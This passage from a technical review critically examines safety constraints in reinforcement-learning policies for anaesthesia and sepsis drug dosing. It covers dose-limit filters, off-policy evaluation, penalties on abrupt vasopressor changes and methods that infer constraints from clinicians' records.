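They also contradict themselves about whether the limits reduce performance. They write that the policy without the projection had a higher estimated return, but their results table shows the full system ahead on all four estimates.

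### Limits on doses and limits on blood pressure

A projection can enforce a dose limit exactly because the software controls the dose. It doesn't control blood pressure. To enforce a minimum of 65 mmHg in the same way, a filter would have to restrict the policy to

$$\{\,a:\ \Pr[\text{pressure}_{t+1}\ge 65\mid s_t,a]\ge 1-\varepsilon\,\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted risk. That probability has to come from a model of how this patient will respond, so the guarantee would depend on the model's accuracy. The set may also be empty. A patient who is losing blood may fall below 65 mmHg whatever dose of propofol the system chooses.

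In simulation, the full system never broke a dose limit, but its patients still had low blood pressure 14.2% of the time, or about 21 minutes in a two-and-a-half-hour operation. That is slightly more than without the projection.

The target range for blood pressure is represented only in the reward, so the policy can accept less time in that range in exchange for lower predicted inflammation. For this reason, Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against representing hard clinical rules only as large negative rewards, and argues that clinicians' authority and checks on individual actions may be necessary.

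Yuan and colleagues conclude that their system achieves its benefits "without safety violations". The full system obeyed every dose limit, but they also report 2.1% unsafe actions, a category they don't define. Those actions must have been unsafe in some other way.

### Benefits without treated patients

The policy has not been used to treat patients. Yuan and colleagues obtained the blood pressure, vasopressor and inflammation results by running each policy in a model of patients learned from the records. They report the model's forecasting errors for four inflammatory markers but not for blood pressure, although stable blood pressure is one of the main benefits they claim.

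The 206 external episodes don't fill this gap, because the paper uses them only to test the inflammation forecasts. The average error for IL-6 was 12% higher at hospitals left out of training than in the internal test. For the dosing policy, the paper presents average results over all 614 episodes in the main cohort, which it elsewhere calls training episodes. A policy may look better on episodes it has trained on than on new ones.

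The reported p-values, including 0.003 for the fall in vasopressor use from 27.0% to 18.4%, account only for variation between simulated episodes. If the model underestimates how much propofol lowers blood pressure, simulating more patients would give a more precise estimate that was still wrong.

### Estimating value from other people's decisions

Yuan and colleagues also estimated the policy's performance directly from the recorded episodes, using four methods of off-policy evaluation.

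**Importance sampling** gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Episode $i$, with total reward $R_i$, gets the weight

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_i w_iR_i.$$

The denominator is the probability that clinicians would choose the recorded dose, which researchers also have to estimate.

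**Weighted importance sampling** divides by the sum of the weights instead of $n$. This makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias.

**Fitted Q-evaluation** trains a new critic for the finished policy, using the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')].$$

The update doesn't take a maximum over actions, so it doesn't systematically select overestimated values. But when the policy favours an action that clinicians rarely took, the update still relies on a value estimated from little data.

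**Doubly robust estimation** starts with a critic's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For a single decision, the estimate is the average of

$$\hat Q(s,\pi)+w\,\big(r-\hat Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat Q(s,\pi)$ is the critic's prediction for the new policy's choice. It is accurate with enough data if either the critic or the weights are correct.

Importance weights become unreliable over long episodes. Suppose an operation has 30 decisions, and at each one clinicians had a 50% chance of choosing the dose that the new policy would choose. Only about one recorded operation in a billion would match the policy throughout. Researchers measure this problem with the effective sample size,

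$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is close to 1 when a single episode dominates the estimate.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found an effective sample size of 0.21% for policies that choose drugs to prevent clots after a stroke. That is equivalent to about 94 of the 44,894 patients, in a problem with only two decisions per patient. The same percentage of 614 burn episodes would be about one episode. Yuan and colleagues report neither an effective sample size nor confidence intervals for their four estimates.

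The estimates range from 1.243 to 1.289, where 1 is the score of the policy that imitates clinicians. Yuan and colleagues argue that this close agreement shows a real improvement, because the methods rest on different assumptions. The agreement is some evidence of improvement. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with simulated patients, similarly argues for combining simulation with importance weights, since neither is sufficient alone.

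But Zhao cautions that agreement between estimators doesn't justify ignoring the assumptions they share. All four estimates for the burn policy use the same records and the same reward, which includes the forecasting model's predictions of IL-6. If anaesthetists chose ketamine for reasons missing from the records, all four could be wrong in the same direction. The 24% to 29% improvement is in this combined reward, which doesn't directly measure survival or recovery.

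### How an apparent improvement can disappear

In sepsis research, these estimates depend heavily on researchers' choices. *Position* (2024) reports that across more than 17,000 evaluation experiments with sepsis data, results varied significantly with the evaluation metric and the problem setup, and random policies sometimes beat learned ones. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) adds that standard metrics, including fitted Q-evaluation, can't detect whether a policy follows clinical principles.

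Rhee traced one false improvement to the stroke policies' reward, which depended on patients' disability three months later. That disability reflects how ill patients were on arrival as well as how well treatment worked. Rhee trained a model to predict the outcome from information available before treatment, then subtracted the prediction from the reward. The table gives the improvement over physicians estimated by fitted Q-evaluation.

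| Reward | Estimated improvement | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Final outcome adjusted for initial condition | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Final outcome and early worsening both adjusted | 0.0025 | 0.291 |

The estimate that looked most convincing shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. It had passed a standard check for unrecorded differences between patients, but that check doesn't test whether the reward reflects patients' initial condition. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could also remove about a quarter of a real treatment effect, which is too little to explain the whole drop.

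The burn data could contain a similar bias. Patients who received ketamine had less inflammation before anaesthesia than those who received only propofol, and 6.9% of them died in intensive care, compared with 12.1%. The learned policy recommends adding ketamine, but a model trained on these records could attribute to the drug a difference that existed before treatment. Yuan and colleagues adjusted their comparisons for recorded differences but acknowledge that unrecorded reasons for choosing ketamine may still bias the results. They call for a randomised trial, with clinicians involved in each decision, before anyone adopts the system.

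## Sudden vasopressor changes, a hazard missing from the constraints

Two of the four limits in the anaesthesia system restrict how quickly a dose may change. Early sepsis policies had no such limit. Their training objective rewarded survival and healthier organs but did nothing to discourage switching a vasopressor on and off.

### Abrupt doses in a learned policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) looked for sudden changes in vasopressor doses. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so dose changes act quickly. A rapid increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a rapid decrease can make blood pressure fall sharply. Fluids have a half-life of hours, so sudden changes in them matter less.

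Jia and colleagues trained a policy on MIMIC-III, the database behind the ICU-Sepsis simulator, using a published deep Q-learning method. The policy chooses among five vasopressor levels, with median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute (the unit for all vasopressor doses below). Clinicians usually regard doses above 0.5 as high. They counted the test patients whose dose would jump at least once between 0 and 0.786, the largest change possible.

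| | Clinicians | Learned policy | Modified policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the largest possible jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated discounted reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy in the last column came from two changes. Jia and colleagues added the change from the previous dose to the state, and they added a penalty to the training loss,

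$$\lambda\,\max\{|\Delta|-0.75,\ 0\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one. The jumps became much rarer but remained three times as common as under clinicians. About three-quarters of the estimated improvement over clinicians disappeared.

The penalty doesn't apply to dose changes below the threshold. A jump from a median dose of 0.04 to one of 0.786 is a change of 0.746, just under the threshold, so it adds nothing to the loss and isn't counted in the table. Jia and colleagues do report that the modified policy's doses were smoother overall.

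It is also unclear how much the penalty helped. The only thing the printed formula takes from the network is its highest-ranked dose, so the penalty's gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Unless the code computes it differently, most of the improvement may have come from the new state variable.

All of these figures describe the policy's recommendations for patients whom clinicians were treating. Patients who received the policy's doses would have reached different states and could have had more or fewer jumps.

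### The AI Clinician and four listed hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy that several of them had helped publish in 2018. With expert clinicians, they defined four hazardous decisions and looked for them at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

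| Hazard | Situation (pressures in mmHg) | Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians made that decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated low blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | A dose above 0.65 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
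| Untreated lack of fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Too much fluid | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres retained | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37% |

Clinicians made one of these hazardous decisions at 21,489 points (2.2%), and the original AI Clinician at 20,079 (2.0%). The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians in three of the categories, but the difference for untreated lack of fluid was not significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the number to 18,929 (1.9%). The estimated value of the AI Clinician's policy also fell, from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the clinicians' policy scored about 0.

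The penalty therefore removed only about 6% of the original policy's hazardous decisions. A filter could have removed all of them, because each hazard depends only on the patient's measurements and the proposed doses, and some treatment always satisfies all four rules.

That filter would still have allowed sudden dose changes. The team had chosen four hazards that each represent an overdose or an underdose of one of the drugs, but a sudden change can occur between two acceptable doses. Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli worked on both studies, so at least two members of the team knew about the problem.

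*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* later found the same problem in a sepsis policy trained with a different algorithm. Vasopressor changes above 0.75 made up 21% of the policy's recommendations, compared with 2.45% for physicians. Researchers have since begun to score new policies on how smoothly they change doses, and Yuan and colleagues' projection enforces a limit directly. It is unclear whether the 0.41% violation rate of Zhang and Mi's guideline filter includes sudden changes.

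### A dose cap and a limit on change

The doses and limits in this example are invented. A policy proposes vasopressor doses of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05 at three successive steps. One filter caps the dose at 0.5. Another limits the change from the previous dose:

$$|a_t-a_{t-1}|\le 0.1.$$

| Step | Proposed dose | Filter with the cap | Filter with the limit on change | Dose under the limit on change |
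| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | Allows | Allows | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.45 | Allows | Blocks | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | Allows | Allows | 0.05 |

The cap allows a ninefold increase followed by an equally abrupt cut. The limit on change blocks the increase. The last column shows the result if the filter then substitutes the nearest allowed dose.

Engineers can't write the limit on dose changes if the state leaves out the previous dose. Suppose two patients have identical measurements $x$, but one has been receiving a dose of 0.40 and the other 0.05. The policy proposes 0.45 for both. The filter should allow this for the first patient and block it for the second. But a filter that receives only the measurements and the proposed dose computes the same value, $\varphi(x,0.45)$, for both patients, so it must be wrong about one of them.

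A stricter rule doesn't help, because no dose is acceptable for both patients. It would have to be at least 0.30 to stay within 0.1 of 0.40, and at most 0.15 to stay within 0.1 of 0.05.

The solution is to add the previous dose to the state:

$$\tilde s_t=(s_t,\ a_{t-1}).$$

A hand-written filter can easily account for the previous dose, because the software can store it. A shield estimated from data can need many more records to do the same. ICU-Sepsis has 713 patient states, and separating them by five previous vasopressor levels would give 3,565. Each would have a fifth as many records on average, which would make intervals like those of Galesloot and colleagues about 2.2 times as wide.

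A limit on change can also block a change that the patient needs. Suppose a patient is receiving a dose of 0.45 when their blood pressure rises dangerously. The filter lets the dose fall only to 0.35, then to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. If the system makes a decision every four hours, the dose reaches 0.05 twelve hours after the first reduction.

The same limit on dose changes can conflict with one of Festor and colleagues' rules, leaving no allowed dose. If a patient is receiving 0.786 and their mean arterial pressure rises above 95, the rule requires a dose of 0.65 or less, while the limit requires at least 0.686.

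Exempting all reductions from the limit would resolve this conflict but would also allow the sharp cuts that can make blood pressure collapse. The exemption would have to depend on blood pressure, because a fast reduction is reasonable when pressure is too high and dangerous when it is barely adequate.

### Harm with and without a listed violation

Let $H$ be the event that treatment harms a patient during an episode, and let $V$ be the event that the episode contains at least one violation of a listed rule. Then

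$$\Pr[H]=\Pr[H\text{ and }V]+\Pr[H\text{ and not }V].$$

A perfect filter makes $\Pr[V]$ zero, so the first term is zero for every policy. The second term still depends on training, because training determines which of the allowed treatments the policy selects. If the policy has learned to alternate between high and low doses, a filter that doesn't limit dose changes will let those doses through as proposed.

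The filter can also increase the second term through the actions it substitutes. Suppose a filter enforces the rule against too much vasopressor by replacing any blocked dose with no drug. A patient is receiving 0.786, their mean arterial pressure reaches 96, and the policy proposes the same dose again. The filter cuts the dose to 0 in one step. This prevents a listed violation but makes the kind of jump that Jia and colleagues counted. If the filter had substituted the nearest allowed dose, the patient would have received 0.65.

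The following numbers, also invented, show how much the substitute could matter among 1,000 patients.

| | Harmed, with a listed violation | Harmed, without one | Total harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Filter that substitutes the nearest allowed dose | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Filter that stops the drug | 0 | 95 | 95 |

A filter reduces total harm only if it removes more patients from the first column than it adds to the second. Some of the 60 patients may have been harmed for reasons unrelated to the violation, so preventing it would move them to the second column without helping them.

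Neither filter has any recorded constraint violations, so engineers can't tell from violation counts that one harms three times as many patients as the other. To detect the difference, they would need data on patient outcomes, or a simulator that, unlike ICU-Sepsis, reproduces the effects of abrupt vasopressor changes.

### What a list of constraints can lack

Specifications can be incomplete in several ways, each causing the filter to make different mistakes. Festor and colleagues themselves mention heart failure, the weakness of central venous pressure as a measure, and patients who need unusually high blood pressure.

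| Gap | Example | What the filter does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing hazard | No rule against rapid fluids for patients with heart failure | Allows a harmful treatment |
| Missing variable | Central venous pressure stands in for fluid volume, which is hard to measure | Misjudges patients in both directions |
| Missing time dependence | A cap on the dose with no limit on change | Allows a harmful sequence of acceptable doses |
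| Missing exception | Clinicians may raise blood pressure deliberately after some brain haemorrhages | Blocks a treatment the patient needs |
| Wrong threshold | "Low" pressure means below 55, while guidelines set an initial target of 65 | Ignores untreated patients between 55 and 65 |

A missing exception is more serious in a filter than in a training penalty, because the filter blocks the action every time, while a large enough expected benefit can outweigh the penalty.

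Records of past treatment can reveal some of these gaps. Clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated in 54% of cases, so either they were wrong more often than right or the rule requiring treatment is missing something. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure, and suggest clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They also think some patients near the end of life remained in the data despite attempts to exclude them. A filter with this rule would have forced treatment on both groups.

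Records are less useful for finding a missing hazard, because there is no rule to compare them with. Jia and colleagues found the sudden changes because they already knew from clinical practice that vasopressor doses should change gradually, and they chose a measurement that would show whether the policy's doses did.

### Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

If nobody can write a complete list, a program might infer the missing rules from expert behaviour. This approach is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. One version for hospital data is the Constraint Transformer, which *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* introduced in 2024. It works in four steps:

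1. A model learns from the records to imitate clinicians and to predict each patient's next state and reward.
2. The researchers set the model an unusually high target reward and let it generate ten-step treatments. They treat these as violations, on the reasoning that a policy chasing more reward than experts achieve will tend to break the experts' constraints.
3. A cost network learns to give low costs to the clinicians' treatments and high costs to the generated ones.
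4. An existing constrained method trains a policy with this cost.

The cost of a treatment sequence $\tau$ is a weighted sum,

$$C(\tau)=\sum_t w_t\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ depends on every state and dose up to step $t$. It can therefore penalise a sudden change even if the current state doesn't include the previous dose.

The paper compares the resulting policy with physicians, with an earlier policy trained without constraints, and with a policy trained using a hand-written cost function that penalizes vasopressor doses above 1 and excessive fluids.

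| | Physicians | Earlier policy | Hand-written cost | Constraint Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vasopressor doses above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest dose | Not reported | Not reported | About 0.001 | 0.11 |

The policy trained with the hand-written cost gave no unsafe doses because it gave almost no drug. The cost's rule allowed doses up to 1, so the rule alone doesn't explain why the policy gave so little, and the training method probably contributed.

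The paper describes the Constraint Transformer's doses as more appropriate, but it also gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range, and the policy's highest dose, 0.11, barely reaches it. The results also don't show that the policy learned to change doses gradually, because doses between 0 and 0.11 can't change by more than 0.11.

The maximum dose of 0.11 is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. The root-mean-square difference from clinicians' vasopressor doses is 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug and 1.13 for the Constraint Transformer policy. If the Constraint Transformer policy never exceeded 0.11, its difference on the same patients could be at most 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11). Either the two results use different units, patients or versions of the policy, or one of them is wrong.

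The learned cost also had little effect on the paper's main measure of performance. The researchers took equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, then calculated the survival rate in the half whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's. A policy unrelated to good treatment should score about 50%. The earlier policy scored 51.2%, the new training method without the cost scored 58.9%, and adding the learned cost raised this to 60.0%.

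For comparison, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to write a cost function from background knowledge they supplied. GPT-4's function included a penalty for sudden vasopressor changes, which their hand-written cost lacked. But the formula as printed penalises only increases, so it would miss an abrupt withdrawal.

An inferred constraint is itself learned. If the model in the first step mispredicts how patients respond, the generated violations may be harmless treatments, or may leave out the dangerous ones. The cost network also treats everything clinicians did as acceptable, including the 2.45% of changes above 0.75. The paper assumes that experts are optimal, both in obeying constraints and in earning reward, and acknowledges that this may not always hold.

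Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, make the reasoning behind such methods explicit. Their method, CF-KKT, learns a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the results. If a changed sequence $u$ appears to earn more than the expert's sequence $u^E$, the method treats it as a violation. They prove that

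$$J(u)>J(u^E)\ \Rightarrow\ c(x_h,u_h)>0\ \text{ at some step } h,$$

where $J$ is the return, including the best safe return available afterwards, and a positive $c$ means that the state $x_h$ and action $u_h$ break the hidden constraint. An optimal expert would have chosen the better sequence if it had been allowed, so it must have been forbidden. The proof assumes exact dynamics, exact future values and a globally optimal expert. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice.

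The assumption about the expert is especially problematic in medicine, where hospitals are interested in offline reinforcement learning because a policy might treat patients better than clinicians do. If clinicians' decisions are not optimal, a treatment that improves on them may be safe but would still be labeled a violation under this reasoning.

On five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that also used 200,000 extra recorded steps from policies that might break the constraint. But a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of a blocked area still broke the constraint in an average of 15 of every 1,000 steps.

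Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, don't try to recover the constraints. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how likely it is that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The reward at each step is then

$$R_t=I(s_t)\,r_d(s_t,a_t)+\big(1-I(s_t)\big)\,r_s(s_t),$$

where $I$ is the classifier's output, $r_d$ is the reward for the task and $r_s$ is a penalty for unfamiliar states. They prove that if $I$ is always exactly 0 or 1, actions outside the demonstrations have expected values no higher than those of the nearest demonstrated ones. They add that this isn't guaranteed when $I$ is a probability, which is what their classifier estimates. SafeQIL also collects new experience during training, so a hospital couldn't use it with records alone.

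CF-KKT evaluates a state and action at a single step, and SafeQIL's classifier evaluates a single state. Neither could infer a limit on dose changes unless engineers had already included the previous dose in the state, which would require them to suspect beforehand that it mattered.

### Staying close to recorded practice

A policy that stays close to what clinicians do may avoid hazards that nobody has listed, because clinicians usually avoid them. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) based their method, OGSRL, on this idea in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*.

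OGSRL first trains a classifier, the guardian, to recognise combinations of patient state and treatment that are common in the records. The guardian returns $\hat g(s,a)=0$ for a familiar combination and 1 for an unfamiliar one. OGSRL then trains a policy in a learned model of patients, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat g(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \bar c_g,$$

which limits the expected discounted number of unfamiliar combinations. This covers states as well as actions, unlike the penalty in conservative Q-learning. Yan and colleagues add explicit cost limits based on two safety thresholds, at least 92% for oxygen saturation and at least 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour for urine output.

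The guardian restricts the policy during training and doesn't check actions afterwards. Yan and colleagues justify this by arguing that real-time corrections are infeasible in medical treatment. That seems too pessimistic for simple dose limits like those in the anaesthesia system.

Their first theorem is about the guardian. With $N$ recorded combinations, the probability that its familiar region extends beyond the true one is at most

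$$\exp\big(-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha)\big),$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the share of recorded combinations that the learned region may leave out, and $\alpha$ is a smaller reference level. If the gap between them is 0.01, this formula requires only 16 records for 99% confidence. That is implausibly few for states and treatments described by 15 numbers. Standard bounds of this type square the gap instead of $N$, which would require about 23,000 records, so the square may be in the wrong place.

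A corollary extends the result to the policy. With probability at least $1-\delta-\beta$, treatment stays in the familiar region for a chosen number of steps, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a faulty guardian and $\beta$ that of a policy leaving the region.

The third theorem states that if designers tighten the cost limits enough to allow for errors in the patient model, the policy will also meet the original expected-cost limits in reality, with probability at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$. The allowance for model error includes the term

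$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N\,h^{2n+m}}},$$

where $h$ is the width over which the model averages similar records. With 13 state variables ($n$) and two drugs ($m$), the exponent is 28. For $h=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, bringing this term down to 0.1 would take more than 100 billion records. The study had at most about 340,000 four-hour steps. Like the bound for constraint-penalised Q-learning, this one is too loose to be useful in practice. Yan and colleagues also used simpler approximations of both the guardian and the patient model in their experiments.

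Their results on sepsis data from MIMIC-III nevertheless support the idea that keeping to familiar treatment can avoid a hazard the constraints don't list. They score each policy on how much its vasopressor dose changes over time.

| | Vasopressor change score | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 4.34 | | 6.32% |
| Constrained policy without the guardian | 50.5 | Almost none | Not available |
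| Constrained policy with the guardian (OGSRL) | 4.34 | 55% | 1.38% |
| Conservative Q-learning without the guardian | 4.18 | 79% | 4.86% |

The explicit limits on oxygen and urine output did not prevent abrupt dose changes, but adding the guardian lowered the change score to the clinicians' level without any rule about such changes. Conservative Q-learning achieved a similar score without a guardian, so penalising unfamiliar actions may be enough for this hazard. Unlike Jia and colleagues, Yan and colleagues don't report the share of patients with a large jump in dose, so their overall score could hide a few.

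The estimated 78% fall in mortality needs more caution because nobody treated patients with the policy. The estimate for clinicians is also surprisingly low, since 23% of the patients whose records were used to build ICU-Sepsis died, and those records came from the same database. Differences in patient selection and in the definition of mortality may explain part of the gap, but the 1.38% estimate does not predict how many patients would die on a ward.

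OGSRL's protection against unlisted hazards depends on recorded practice being safe. The same is true of SPIBB, which copies the baseline policy where data are scarce. OGSRL's guardian learns which treatments are common, but a common treatment can be harmful. In the data that Festor and colleagues examined, clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated 15,630 times. A guardian trained on those records could easily classify withholding treatment as familiar, and a policy could then repeat it without exceeding the limit on unfamiliar treatment.

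Yan and colleagues added their explicit limits partly because the data may contain unsafe treatment. Those limits would respond to untreated low blood pressure only if it reduced the patient's oxygen saturation or urine output.
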